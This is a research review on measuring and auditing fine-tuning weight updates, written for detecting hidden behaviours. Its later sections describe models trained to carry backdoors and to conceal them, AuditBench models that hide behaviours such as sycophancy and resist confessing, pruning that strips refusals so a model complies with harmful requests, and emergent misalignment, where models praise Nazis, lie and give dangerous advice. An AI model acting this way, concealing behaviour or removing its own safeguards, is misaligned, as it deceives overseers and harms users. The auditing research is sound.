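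Kawamoto and colleagues attribute the agreement between seeds to the start of training. All runs on one task begin with the same gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. In a simplified model of LoRA training where this gradient stays fixed, every run's update has a positive component in the direction opposite to it, so the cosine between two runs' updates is positive on average. Real gradients change during training, and the argument does not determine how large the cosine will be.

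The generic part is small in these adapters too, at about 1.4% of the energy, but it is enough to identify the base model. Kawamoto and colleagues compared each adapter with reference adapters trained on other tasks and chose the base model with the highest average cosine similarity. They were right all 168 times. They were right 26% of the time when they used only the sizes of the updates and 24% when they used singular values, compared with 14% for guessing.

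### How much of a preference update is the preference

The preference runs come closest to measuring a behaviour-specific part in the same way. Like the rank measures, subspace overlap does not distinguish Altaf's real run from the control with half its labels swapped. The real run's overlap is 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with a second real run. But swapping a pair's labels reverses that pair's effect on the weights, and overlap does not detect the reversal because it ignores sign.

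The signed cosine is 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.001 between the second real run and the control, although the two runs share 16% of their training examples in both comparisons. By the reasoning above, about 8% of a preference update's energy is a consistent response to the labels, and almost none is a response to the text alone.

Some of that 8% may come from the shared pairs, whose labels agree in the two real runs but only about half the time in the control. Sharing pairs matters, since the real run that used exactly the same pairs as the control has a cosine of 0.040 with it. The 8% is a rough estimate because it comes from one control on one model. It also concerns a preference spread over the whole training set, not a narrow behaviour planted in a few examples.

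### Models from different groups

Qi and colleagues compared eight pairs of released models. The two models in each pair were supposed to come from the same base through separate post-training. They calculated cosines only for the part of each update that connects the base model's existing directions in new ways. The part outside those directions, which they left out, typically holds 26% to 56% of the energy.

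All but one of the cosines lie between 0.003 and 0.146, and all are above the range for random updates. Whether both models were trained with reinforcement learning or one with supervised fine-tuning made little consistent difference. The agreement is weak even though these pairs often share a subject such as mathematics, which means the cosines mix the generic and domain parts of the updates.

The exception is a pair of 14-billion-parameter models, UniReason-SFT and UniReason-RL, whose updates have a cosine of 0.98 and are nearly equal in size. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the matched data and amount of computation, and conclude that choosing between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning has almost no effect on an update's direction. That would be surprising, since Altaf's two Python runs shared a training method and most of their examples but reached only 0.45 and 0.68.

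A simpler explanation is that the two models share more training history than the comparison accounts for. If both descend from a checkpoint that already differed from the stated base, subtracting the base leaves that difference in both updates and pushes their cosine towards 1. The paper's results hint at this, because they list the reinforcement learning model's starting score as 49.1, which is the supervised model's score, while the base model scores 17.2. For reinforcement learning runs that began at a base model, the listed starting score is the base model's.

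The cosine of 0.98 would also be consistent with the reinforcement learning model having started from the supervised one. If it did, and then moved in a perpendicular direction, its step would have to be about 19% as large as the supervised update. Qi and colleagues found steps of up to about 17% of the total update in chains where reinforcement learning did follow supervised fine-tuning. Comparing the checkpoints directly would show whether that happened here. Until then, the pair is weak evidence that matched data produce matched weights.

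### Why subtracting one control can add noise

If an auditor has a clean fine-tune of the same base model, it is tempting to subtract its update from the suspect's and search what is left. For two updates of equal size with cosine c, the energy of the difference is

‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖A‖‖B‖c = 2(1 − c)‖A‖²

With c = 0.19, the value for the two instruction runs on Qwen, the difference has 1.62 times the energy of the original update. Subtraction removes the common 19% but keeps the 81% specific to the suspect and adds another 81% from the control. The energy falls only if c is above 0.5, and none of the repeats with a new data sample reached that value.

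Averaging several controls helps, because their run-specific parts partly cancel. If n controls agree with the suspect and with one another at cosine c, subtracting their average leaves (1 − c)(1 + 1/n) times the original energy:

| Cosine | Example | One control | Average of five | Very many controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Unrelated data | 1.99 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | Wikipedia, Qwen | 1.84 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
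| 0.19 | Instructions, Qwen | 1.62 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 0.42 | Instructions, SmolLM2 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

If a planted behaviour accounts for 1% of a suspect's energy, subtracting one unrelated control reduces its share to 0.5% of what remains. Even a matched control helps little if the rest of the run differs. Altaf's real preference update and its control are equally large and have a cosine of 0.040, so their difference has 1.92 times the energy of either. The difference would still be right on average over many pairs of runs, but an auditor has only one suspect to test.

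Scaling the control down before subtracting it avoids adding noise but removes little of the update. The best scaling factor for a single control is c, which leaves 1 − c² of the update's energy, or 96% at c = 0.19.

### How token rankings can agree when the updates do not

Khilar's correlation of 0.78 and the cosines near zero both come from versions of SmolLM2-360M. They differ mostly because the token score measures how much an update changes a matrix's output, but not the direction of the change. For a token whose typical input to the matrix is the vector x, the score is ‖ΔW x‖, the length of the change in the output.

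Two small updates show the difference:

| | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First row | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Second row | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Output for the input (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Output for the input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

No entry is non-zero in both matrices, so their cosine is exactly zero. Yet both updates amplify the input (1, 0) three times as much as the input (0, 1). Each input gets the same score from both updates, because the score depends on ΔW only through ΔWᵀΔW, which for both is the diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. Both updates would therefore rank any list of tokens identically, with a correlation of 1.

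Training makes such agreement likely. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the matrix's input and the error signal at its output. The inputs come largely from the base model, whatever the fine-tuning data, and are usually much larger in some directions than in others. The error signals depend on the new text. Updates built from many such products will therefore tend to share input directions but pair them with different outputs. This is an inference from the form of the gradient, and the optimiser makes the pattern less exact by rescaling each weight's step separately.

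It also cannot be the full explanation. When Altaf repeated the overlap measurement with input directions, runs on different data overlapped less than they did with output directions. But a correlation across tokens measures something different from the overlap of 16 equally weighted directions. If tokens differ mainly along one or two input directions that both updates amplify, the two updates' token scores can be highly correlated even when their other directions disagree. If some tokens have longer input vectors, they will also score higher under almost any update, including a random one.

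Part of the correlation may come from the method. Khilar measures updates from a trusted reference, which can be another clean fine-tune, and doesn't specify whether the two fine-tunes behind the 0.78 had the same reference. If they did, the comparison was between A − R and B − R, where A and B are the fine-tunes and R is the reference. Because both differences contain −R, they would have a cosine of 0.5 even if A, B and R were perpendicular to each other and equally large. Khilar also doesn't specify the type of correlation or the layer, so the exact value deserves less weight than the general finding.

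An auditor's correction therefore works better on token scores than on weights. Correcting a suspect's update with the average weights of unrelated clean fine-tunes removes almost nothing, because the entries differ from one fine-tune to the next. The token scores are similar across fine-tunes, so their average is a good estimate of each token's ordinary level. This helps explain why Khilar's standardisation, which works on the scores, succeeds.

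### The universal subspace claim

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that networks with the same architecture converge on the same small set of weight directions in each layer, regardless of their initial weights, task or subject. The evidence comes from more than 1,200 models, including about 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B.

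Their method is close to principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of data varies most. They stack the same weight matrix from every model, subtract an average, and keep just enough of the top directions to capture a chosen share of the variance. To reconstruct one model, they project its weights onto those directions and add the average back. In their collections, a few directions capture most of the variance, far fewer than would be needed if every model used its own directions.

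If this holds for adapters, it would not contradict the low cosines, because two adapters can use the same directions with different coefficients, just as two arrows can lie in the same plane at right angles. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, restricting the outputs to 16 shared directions still leaves 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 coefficients that can differ between adapters. A good reconstruction shows that the shared directions are enough to represent the adapters, but not that the adapters learned the same thing.

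The larger problem is that models may share directions for reasons unrelated to what they learned, because fine-tunes of one base start from the same weights. Kaushik and colleagues subtract an average that has one value per feature, applied across the whole matrix, so most of the base model's weights remain in the data. The released Qwen3-8B update is 8.4% as large as the weights it changes, so it has only 0.7% of their energy (squared size). In a collection of fully fine-tuned models with updates of that size, the common base would dominate any analysis of the full weights.

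Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their theory and their method here. In the idealised case where the theory does apply to weights, they subtract the average model, which removes the base. They also describe the theory as a motivation, not a proof. It shows that the error in estimating a shared subspace shrinks with the square root of the number of models, but not that a small shared subspace exists. Going from 50 models to 500 reduces this part of the error about threefold.

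A shared base explains why the models have the same directions, but not necessarily why a few directions hold most of the energy, since the base weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B need 59% of their directions to hold 90% of it. The 500 Mistral adapters are a better test because an adapter contains only the fine-tuning update.

LoRA fills A with random numbers before training. If many adapters in a collection began with the same random seed, their A matrices would share directions before any training, and an analysis of A alone would find those directions. The choice of layers could also matter, because Kaushik and colleagues choose them partly with a score that favours collections whose models have similar spectra. This may favour the layers where shared structure is easiest to find.

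Even with different seeds and the base weights removed, the base model's geometry could create a subspace that its fine-tunes share, in the way described for token scores. That would be a real and useful common property, but specific to that base model. The CLIP adapters suggest that this kind of sharing doesn't extend across base models. Adapters for the same task on different bases with the same architecture had an average cosine similarity of 0.0002.

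Directions inside attention heads have no reason to match across separately trained models unless someone aligns them first, because one can rotate a standard head's query and key vectors together without changing what the model computes. Kawamoto and colleagues use a restricted version of this argument, in which coordinates only swap places or change sign, to show that updates from independently trained bases should be nearly perpendicular if each base settled on its own arrangement at random. Models that Kaushik and colleagues trained from scratch, such as a ResNet-50 image classifier, provide more direct evidence on the claim about initial weights than any collection of fine-tunes, but they are less relevant to the auditor's problem.

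A stronger test would compare real adapters with adapters trained from the same base on meaningless data, and with random adapters of the same size and starting seed. If all of them fitted the subspace equally well, the fit would be weak evidence about learning. For now, the evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which fine-tunes of one base model favour some directions over others. Altaf's overlaps of 0.12 to 0.22 are consistent with this, but also show that most of the strongest directions still change with the data.

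### Splitting updates into shared and unique parts

Some researchers try to use what updates share to edit models more precisely. They call a fine-tuning update a task vector, because adding it to the base model gives the model a skill and subtracting it can take one away. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) splits each task vector into a shared part and a unique part.

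Two updates fully share an output direction if both can produce it. Projecting onto the output space of one update and then of the other leaves such a direction unchanged and shrinks the rest. In this method, a direction counts as shared if it keeps at least 85% of its length, which corresponds to an angle of up to about 23 degrees between the two spaces. The shared part of an update is its projection onto these directions, and the unique part is what remains.

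Separating the shared and unique parts of updates is useful in practice. Damirchi and colleagues added the updates for eight image tasks to one CLIP model. Average accuracy was 69.0% with ordinary task vectors and 73.6% when they also added the part shared by each pair of tasks as a further vector. The improvement may come partly from having more strengths to adjust, since each of the 28 pairs adds a vector with its own strength. In a language model, subtracting only the unique part of an update trained on toxic text reduced toxicity by 47% while preserving performance on general knowledge tests.

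But "shared" here means only that two updates can write to the same output directions, even if they make different changes. The two small matrices from the token example can both produce any output in the plane, so this method would classify them as entirely shared, although their cosine is zero. Any two square updates of full rank would give the same result unless one first discarded their weaker directions. The result also depends on which other updates are in the pool. The format of a conversation could count as shared if every update came from conversational text, but as unique if the others came from code.

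The unique part of an update is therefore not the same as the behaviour-specific part, because it can also contain the topic and wording of the training data, along with much of what would change if someone repeated the run. If subtracting the unique part removes a behaviour, an auditor still doesn't know which of its contents produced that behaviour.

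## Experiments that remove or isolate part of an update

Measuring an update shows where it is large or unusual. To find out which part causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the update and run the model again. Adding only one part to the base model tests whether that part is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and removing it from the full update tests whether it is necessary.

The tests for necessity and sufficiency can give different results. If a model has learned the same backdoor in two separate layers, either copy is sufficient, so removing only one leaves the backdoor working. If one layer detects the trigger and another produces the payload, removing the update to either layer disables the backdoor, but neither update is sufficient alone.

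*ProjLens* (2026) applies both tests to backdoors in the projector, the component that passes image information to a language model. It finds the strongest singular directions of the difference between the poisoned and clean weights. The sufficiency test adds these directions to the clean weights, and the necessity test subtracts them from the poisoned weights. *ProjLens* concludes that the backdoor relies on a small number of directions.

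### Grafting a few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, ran an early sufficiency test on RoBERTa-base, a small language model fine-tuned on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They copied a few fine-tuned weights into the base model and left everything else alone:

W(grafted) = W(base) + M ⊙ ΔW

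Here M is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which weights to copy, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. To choose M, they started from the weights that had moved most during fine-tuning and adjusted the selection for 100 training steps to reduce the model's error on the task. When the training sets were large, grafted models that copied only 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned models' performance. Copying the weights that had moved most, without adjusting the selection, worked much worse, so the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to its importance.

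This result depends on how the model was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain gradient descent for most experiments. When they used AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, they could not find small sets of weights that worked well. Adding a penalty on the total weight change during fine-tuning made grafting work again. The skill may therefore be concentrated in a few weights only when training encourages it.

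The search for M also involves some learning, because it uses examples of the task to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, and specifying that choice takes about 125,000 bits. Grafting can therefore locate only skills that are already known, since an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no such examples.

*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) uses the same idea to combine models. It adds an explicit penalty on the number of selected weights, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues limited the number by stopping the search early. The two methods perform similarly on twelve language tasks, but *Localize-and-Stitch* produces better combined models on eight image tasks.

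### Dropping most of an update at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that it can matter surprisingly little which entries of an update are kept. Their method, DARE (drop and rescale), sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p). They could drop 90% of the entries, and in some models 99%, with little loss of performance. Without the rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% noticeably harmed the models.

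DARE works because each output of a weight matrix is a sum of many terms. Randomly dropping a fraction p of the terms and multiplying the rest by 1/(1 − p) leaves the sum unchanged on average, but adds a random error whose variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared terms. When 99% of the terms are dropped, the typical error is √(99/4,096), or 16% of the sum, for 4,096 equal terms, and 36% for 768. This helps explain why larger models, which have wider matrices, tolerate more dropping. The error is much larger relative to the sum if the terms have different signs and mostly cancel.

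The fact that 1% of the entries can be sufficient doesn't show that the skill is located in them, because another random 1% with no entries in common could also be sufficient. Neither selection would then be necessary. At p = 0.99, the thinned update can still produce the same skill even though it is very different from the original by the measures in the previous sections, with about 100 times the energy and a cosine of only 0.1 with the original.

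Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, studied when the method fails. When they dropped 99% of the update to BERT, another small language model, its score on a grammar test fell from 56 to 4 and its accuracy on a sentiment test fell from 90% to 51%, which is about chance. The standard rescaling keeps the average output right but makes the random errors too large. Multiplying the remaining weight changes by a smaller factor raised the grammar score to 49 and the sentiment accuracy to 86%. Penalising large weight changes during fine-tuning raised them to 57 and 88%.

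Yu and colleagues had already found that DARE fails on models that went through long further pre-training, which changes individual weights by up to about 0.03, compared with at most 0.002 in typical fine-tunes. All of these experiments tested ordinary skills, so they don't show whether a rarely used backdoor would survive the same noise.

### Removing the weights behind refusals

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed weights from Llama2-chat models to test whether the models need them to refuse harmful requests. They worked on the full weights, not just the changes made by fine-tuning, so they may also have removed things the models learned before fine-tuning.

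One experiment estimated how much setting each weight to zero would affect a model's refusals and, separately, its answers to ordinary instructions. It then removed weights that mattered for refusals but were not among the most important for ordinary answers. Removing less than 3% of the weights made a 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

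Removing directions gave a similar result. When the six directions most important for refusals were removed and the 96 most important for ordinary answers were protected, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests in normal use and up to 97% under attack, while general accuracy stayed at 58%. Without this protection, removing only the most important direction for refusals reduced accuracy to 38%, so the strongest directions for refusals were also important for general ability.

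In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) doubt that safety has directions of its own. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and treated the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay in this subspace. For comparison, they did the same with random subspaces that kept an equal share of the energy.

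The candidate subspace preserved more of the maths improvement than the random ones, but also more of the harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing the subspace from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers. This damaged maths ability faster than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. They conclude that almost any change along these directions strongly affects the model.

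These results are consistent with those of Wei and colleagues, who got a clean removal only after protecting what the model needed for ordinary answers. They also show why an experiment that picks out the strongest directions needs a comparison with other directions of equal energy. A large effect alone could mean only that the model is sensitive to changes in those strongest directions.

### Rank-1 truncation on AuditBench

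In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to test auditing methods on hidden behaviours. Each version plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

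For each behaviour, some models learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and others learned from 6,000 conversation transcripts, half of which demonstrated it. A second round of training then taught the models not to confess. Some imitated evasive answers, while others were trained with KTO, a preference method that also penalises confessions.

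In the standard audit, an AI investigator talks to a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Without special tools, the investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best tool in the original study raised this to 58.0% by showing the investigator how the model continues a wide range of texts outside the chat format.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a method called SVD rank truncation. It keeps only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update:

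ΔW ≈ σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

where σ₁ is the largest singular value, and u₁ and v₁ are its output and input directions. The developers had noticed that most matrices in one AuditBench adapter had stable ranks between 1 and 2, which means that the strongest direction holds at least half of the energy. They guessed that this direction contains the hidden behaviour and that weaker ones contain the training to conceal it. If so, a model with only the strongest directions should have the behaviour and talk about it freely. They acknowledged that no theory predicts such a neat division.

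In their first experiments, they truncated all 56 adapters and asked each model 15 general questions about unusual tendencies it might have. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another language model compared the guesses with the true behaviour. They repeated the experiment nine times. The table gives the success rates next to the confession rates that Sheshadri and colleagues measured on questions the models had not seen in training.

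| Training data for the behaviour | Confessions before concealment training | Confessions after KTO | Success with truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 51% | 2% | 85–98% |
| Transcripts | 9% | 1% | 18–38% |

The ICML paper reports the same pattern. Truncation improved substantially on earlier methods for models trained on documents, but its results were near the baseline for models trained on transcripts. It also worked better for behaviours that appear in many conversations, such as building an emotional bond with the user, than for behaviours limited to particular situations, such as inserting hidden messages into synthetic training data.

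One success was a model trained to praise Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, it said only that it hedged too much. With the truncated adapter, it said it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, which is close to the trained behaviour.

The comparison with AuditBench's other tools is not quite fair, because the original investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a smaller model than GPT-5 and could choose its own questions. A fairer baseline would give GPT-5 the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 questions.

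The developers offered two explanations for the gap between models trained on documents and those trained on transcripts. The first is that models trained on documents have read explicit descriptions of their behaviour, so they can describe it once they stop hiding it. Models trained on transcripts have mostly seen examples, and the confession rates in the table suggest that few of them could describe the behaviour even before the concealment training. The second is that adapters trained on transcripts have higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and its concealment may be mixed across several directions.

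They also tried truncation on a model from an earlier auditing study that had been trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. For example, it would write "15.0 push-ups" because the reward model supposedly preferred numbers with decimals. The investigator, still limited to ten guesses, found no biases with one direction kept per matrix and three biases with either two or three directions kept. The investigator suspected that reward models were involved only with three directions.

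This fits the idea that several behaviours need several directions, and the adapter had higher stable ranks than the AuditBench adapters. But this is only one model, and we can't tell whether truncation helped without a result for the full adapter.

### Isolating the behaviour or weakening its concealment

Truncation may have worked by weakening the effect of the concealment training rather than by isolating the behaviour. Concealment was trained last and may be easier to disrupt. If so, many kinds of damage to the update would make these models confess, and the strongest direction would have no special role.

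The confession rates support this objection. Before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed often and transcript-trained models rarely did, so undoing that training alone would produce much the same pattern as the truncation results. The developers expected that truncation would, at best, restore the model as it was before concealment.

Truncating an update also weakens it, so a useful control is to scale down the whole update until it has the same energy (the sum of its squared strengths) as the truncated one. Consider an update with one direction of strength 4 for the behaviour and a perpendicular one of strength 3 for concealment. Its energy is 16 + 9 = 25, and truncation keeps only the first direction, with energy 16. Multiplying the whole update by 0.8 also leaves an energy of 16, but keeps both directions, at strengths 3.2 and 2.4. If the scaled model discloses the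 behaviour as often as the truncated one, choosing a direction was unnecessary. If only the truncated model discloses it, weakening the update is not enough to explain the result.

The other control keeps a random mixture of the update's directions, scaled to the same energy. It would show whether the strongest direction reveals more than an arbitrary part of the same update. Random directions unrelated to the update would be a weaker test because they contain nothing the model learned and would probably leave it behaving like the base model. Both controls are easy to run because they need only new answers to the same 15 questions.

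AuditBench also makes a more direct check possible. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the concealment as a separate LoRA adapter while keeping the first one frozen, and then added the two together. If D₁ is the update from the behaviour adapter and D₂ the update from the concealment adapter, the strength of the strongest direction splits exactly:

σ₁ = u₁ᵀD₁v₁ + u₁ᵀD₂v₁

If the developers' guess is right, nearly all of σ₁ should come from D₁. Even that would not show a perfect separation, because D₂ probably contains some of the behaviour too. The concealment adapter's training data included 1,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, to keep the model from forgetting it.

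The separate adapters also make AuditBench an unusually favourable test. If the behaviour adapter is larger than the concealment adapter, truncation could separate them for that reason alone. A model that learned both in one continuous run might not have such a clear division between them. There is also little reason to expect the method to work unchanged on full fine-tunes. In Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen model, the strongest direction held only 4.2% of the energy on average, so truncating to that direction would discard nearly all of the update.

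The ICML paper interprets its results as evidence that the behavioural changes from fine-tuning are "geometrically concentrated". The stable ranks show that the energy of these adapters is concentrated, but the controls are needed to show that the behaviour is too. The paper's other method, adversarial decoding, weakens the claim. It amplifies differences between the next-token predictions of the fine-tuned model and a reference model, without selecting any directions in the weights. It performs as well as truncation, so the hidden information can be recovered without isolating a direction.

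*LoRAcles* trains language models to take adapter weights as input and answer questions about what the adapter learned, which is another approach that doesn't depend on one direction. It reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. Truncation may still be useful for auditing even if it works only by disrupting concealment, but its success would then be weak evidence of where the behaviour is stored.

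### Redundancy and repair

Even if the controls showed that the strongest direction is enough to produce a behaviour, removing it might not remove the behaviour. The natural next experiment on AuditBench is to delete only the strongest direction from each matrix and measure both the behaviour and confessions. If the behaviour persisted, the model would have learned it redundantly.

Redundancy is common in the other experiments. DARE works with many different random selections, and Khilar's backdoor survived after every weight used to find its trigger had returned to its base value. Wei and colleagues found that models can also develop new routes around the weights most important for refusals. They froze those weights and fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, which is known to weaken safety. After 100 examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests when nothing was frozen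 and 89% when 67% of the weights were frozen. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, reducing compliance from 53% to 23%.

Removal can work when researchers have a good reference for comparison. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares backdoored and clean fine-tunes of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Their updates have nearly identical singular values, and most of their directions are less than 30 degrees apart. The backdoor uses a few directions that differ from the clean update, and projecting these out removes the backdoor. The method approximates the missing clean model by fine-tuning the pre-trained weights for a few steps.

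In these models, keeping the strongest direction would be a poor way to look for the backdoor, because the backdoor does not stand out by strength. The small angles are harder to interpret, because they are notable only if the comparison uses relatively few directions.

Removing a direction can also damage behaviours other than the target. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds a backdoor direction by comparing a model's average activations on prompts with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. Removing that direction from the weights also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the backdoor and the refusals share directions. The proposed repair first identifies the refusal directions, then protects them while removing the backdoor.

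## When narrow training data changes behaviour broadly

Most of the planted behaviours so far were meant to be narrow, such as agreeing with a user's wrong answer after a certain phrase. But narrow training data can also change behaviour broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

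The usual test asks open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and has another language model score each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 others that they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight afterwards because their results were interesting, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

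Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned to write secure code for the same requests. The other learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on these tests, so the insecure code alone does not explain the effect.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on a reasoning model. Because a reward is a number and contains no malicious wording to imitate, this suggests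 that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that training could strengthen.

### A direction shared by many fine-tunes

In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, it appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters and with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on one weight matrix. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. Even a very simple update can therefore change behaviour across many subjects.

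Soligo and colleagues then looked for the cause in these models' activations. They averaged one model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers. Adding the resulting vector to the original model's activations made it misaligned. Removing the vector's direction from other fine-tunes, trained on different data, made them more aligned.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether such a direction exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. The strongest directions of this difference were similar across four unrelated subject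 areas, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, removing them during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training data taught, so these directions may represent bad advice of any kind. Removing them after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

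Fine-tuning can change models' activations in similar ways without changing their weights in similar ways. Nadaf compared the activation shifts in the models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and found a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But the part of each weight update that Nadaf matched to the shared directions was only 0.3% of that update, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. This may be because the calculation picked out the wrong weights, since the weight directions it edited overlapped little with those that affect misalignment.

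Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in a model with 3 billion parameters. They studied its attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention part. For each of the three kinds of bad advice, they ranked 368 heads by how far each one moved the activations towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five every time. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

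| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine questions. Some of the agreement between rankings may also be unrelated to the trained behaviour, because some heads could strongly affect this part of the model after any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a harmless fine-tune in the same way would test that.

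Studies using other methods also found shared components. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing weights involved in harmful answers on one subject often reduced the misalignment caused by later fine-tuning on another. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates the features responsible, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

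### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Training on bad medical advice rewards a model only for giving bad medical advice. It could learn to do that and nothing else, so it is not obvious why it learns something broader. Soligo and colleagues studied this in 2026 by adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions:

total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × KL(fine-tuned, original)

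The KL divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty suppressed the broad misalignment, so narrower solutions exist. But according to the account of that work in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the general solution needs a smaller weight update and is more stable. The misalignment became broad again after only brief training without the penalty.

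A toy example shows how all of this could happen. Suppose a model represents a medical question by the vector (0.8, 0.6) and an everyday question by (1, 0), and fine-tuning learns a vector w. The tendency to give a harmful answer rises by the dot product of w and the question's vector. The shortest w that raises this tendency by 1 on medical questions is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and also raises the tendency on everyday questions by 0.8. The narrow solution, which leaves everyday questions unchanged, is w = (0, 1.67), which is 67% longer.

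Both solutions do equally well on the medical questions, so the training data don't favour the narrow one. Training from zero on medical questions alone moves w along (0.8, 0.6) to the broad solution. If a penalty first forces w to (0, 1.67), further training on medical questions without the penalty still moves w along (0.8, 0.6) and makes everyday answers worse again.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning rate over time, without a penalty (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and searched for runs that fitted the training data at least as well as others but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On 320 test questions, the largest alignment advantage among these runs was about 2 points out of 100. In most of their experiments, runs that fitted the training data better tended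 to be more misaligned. This doesn't show that narrow solutions are rare, because changing the learning rate doesn't steer training towards them.

In their other experiment, which is closer to the toy example, they measured how fine-tuning changed the activation at the last token of each prompt. The main directions of change on the training prompts were enough to reconstruct the changes on unrelated test prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. The reconstruction worked better for test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, while overlap with random directions explained 3%.

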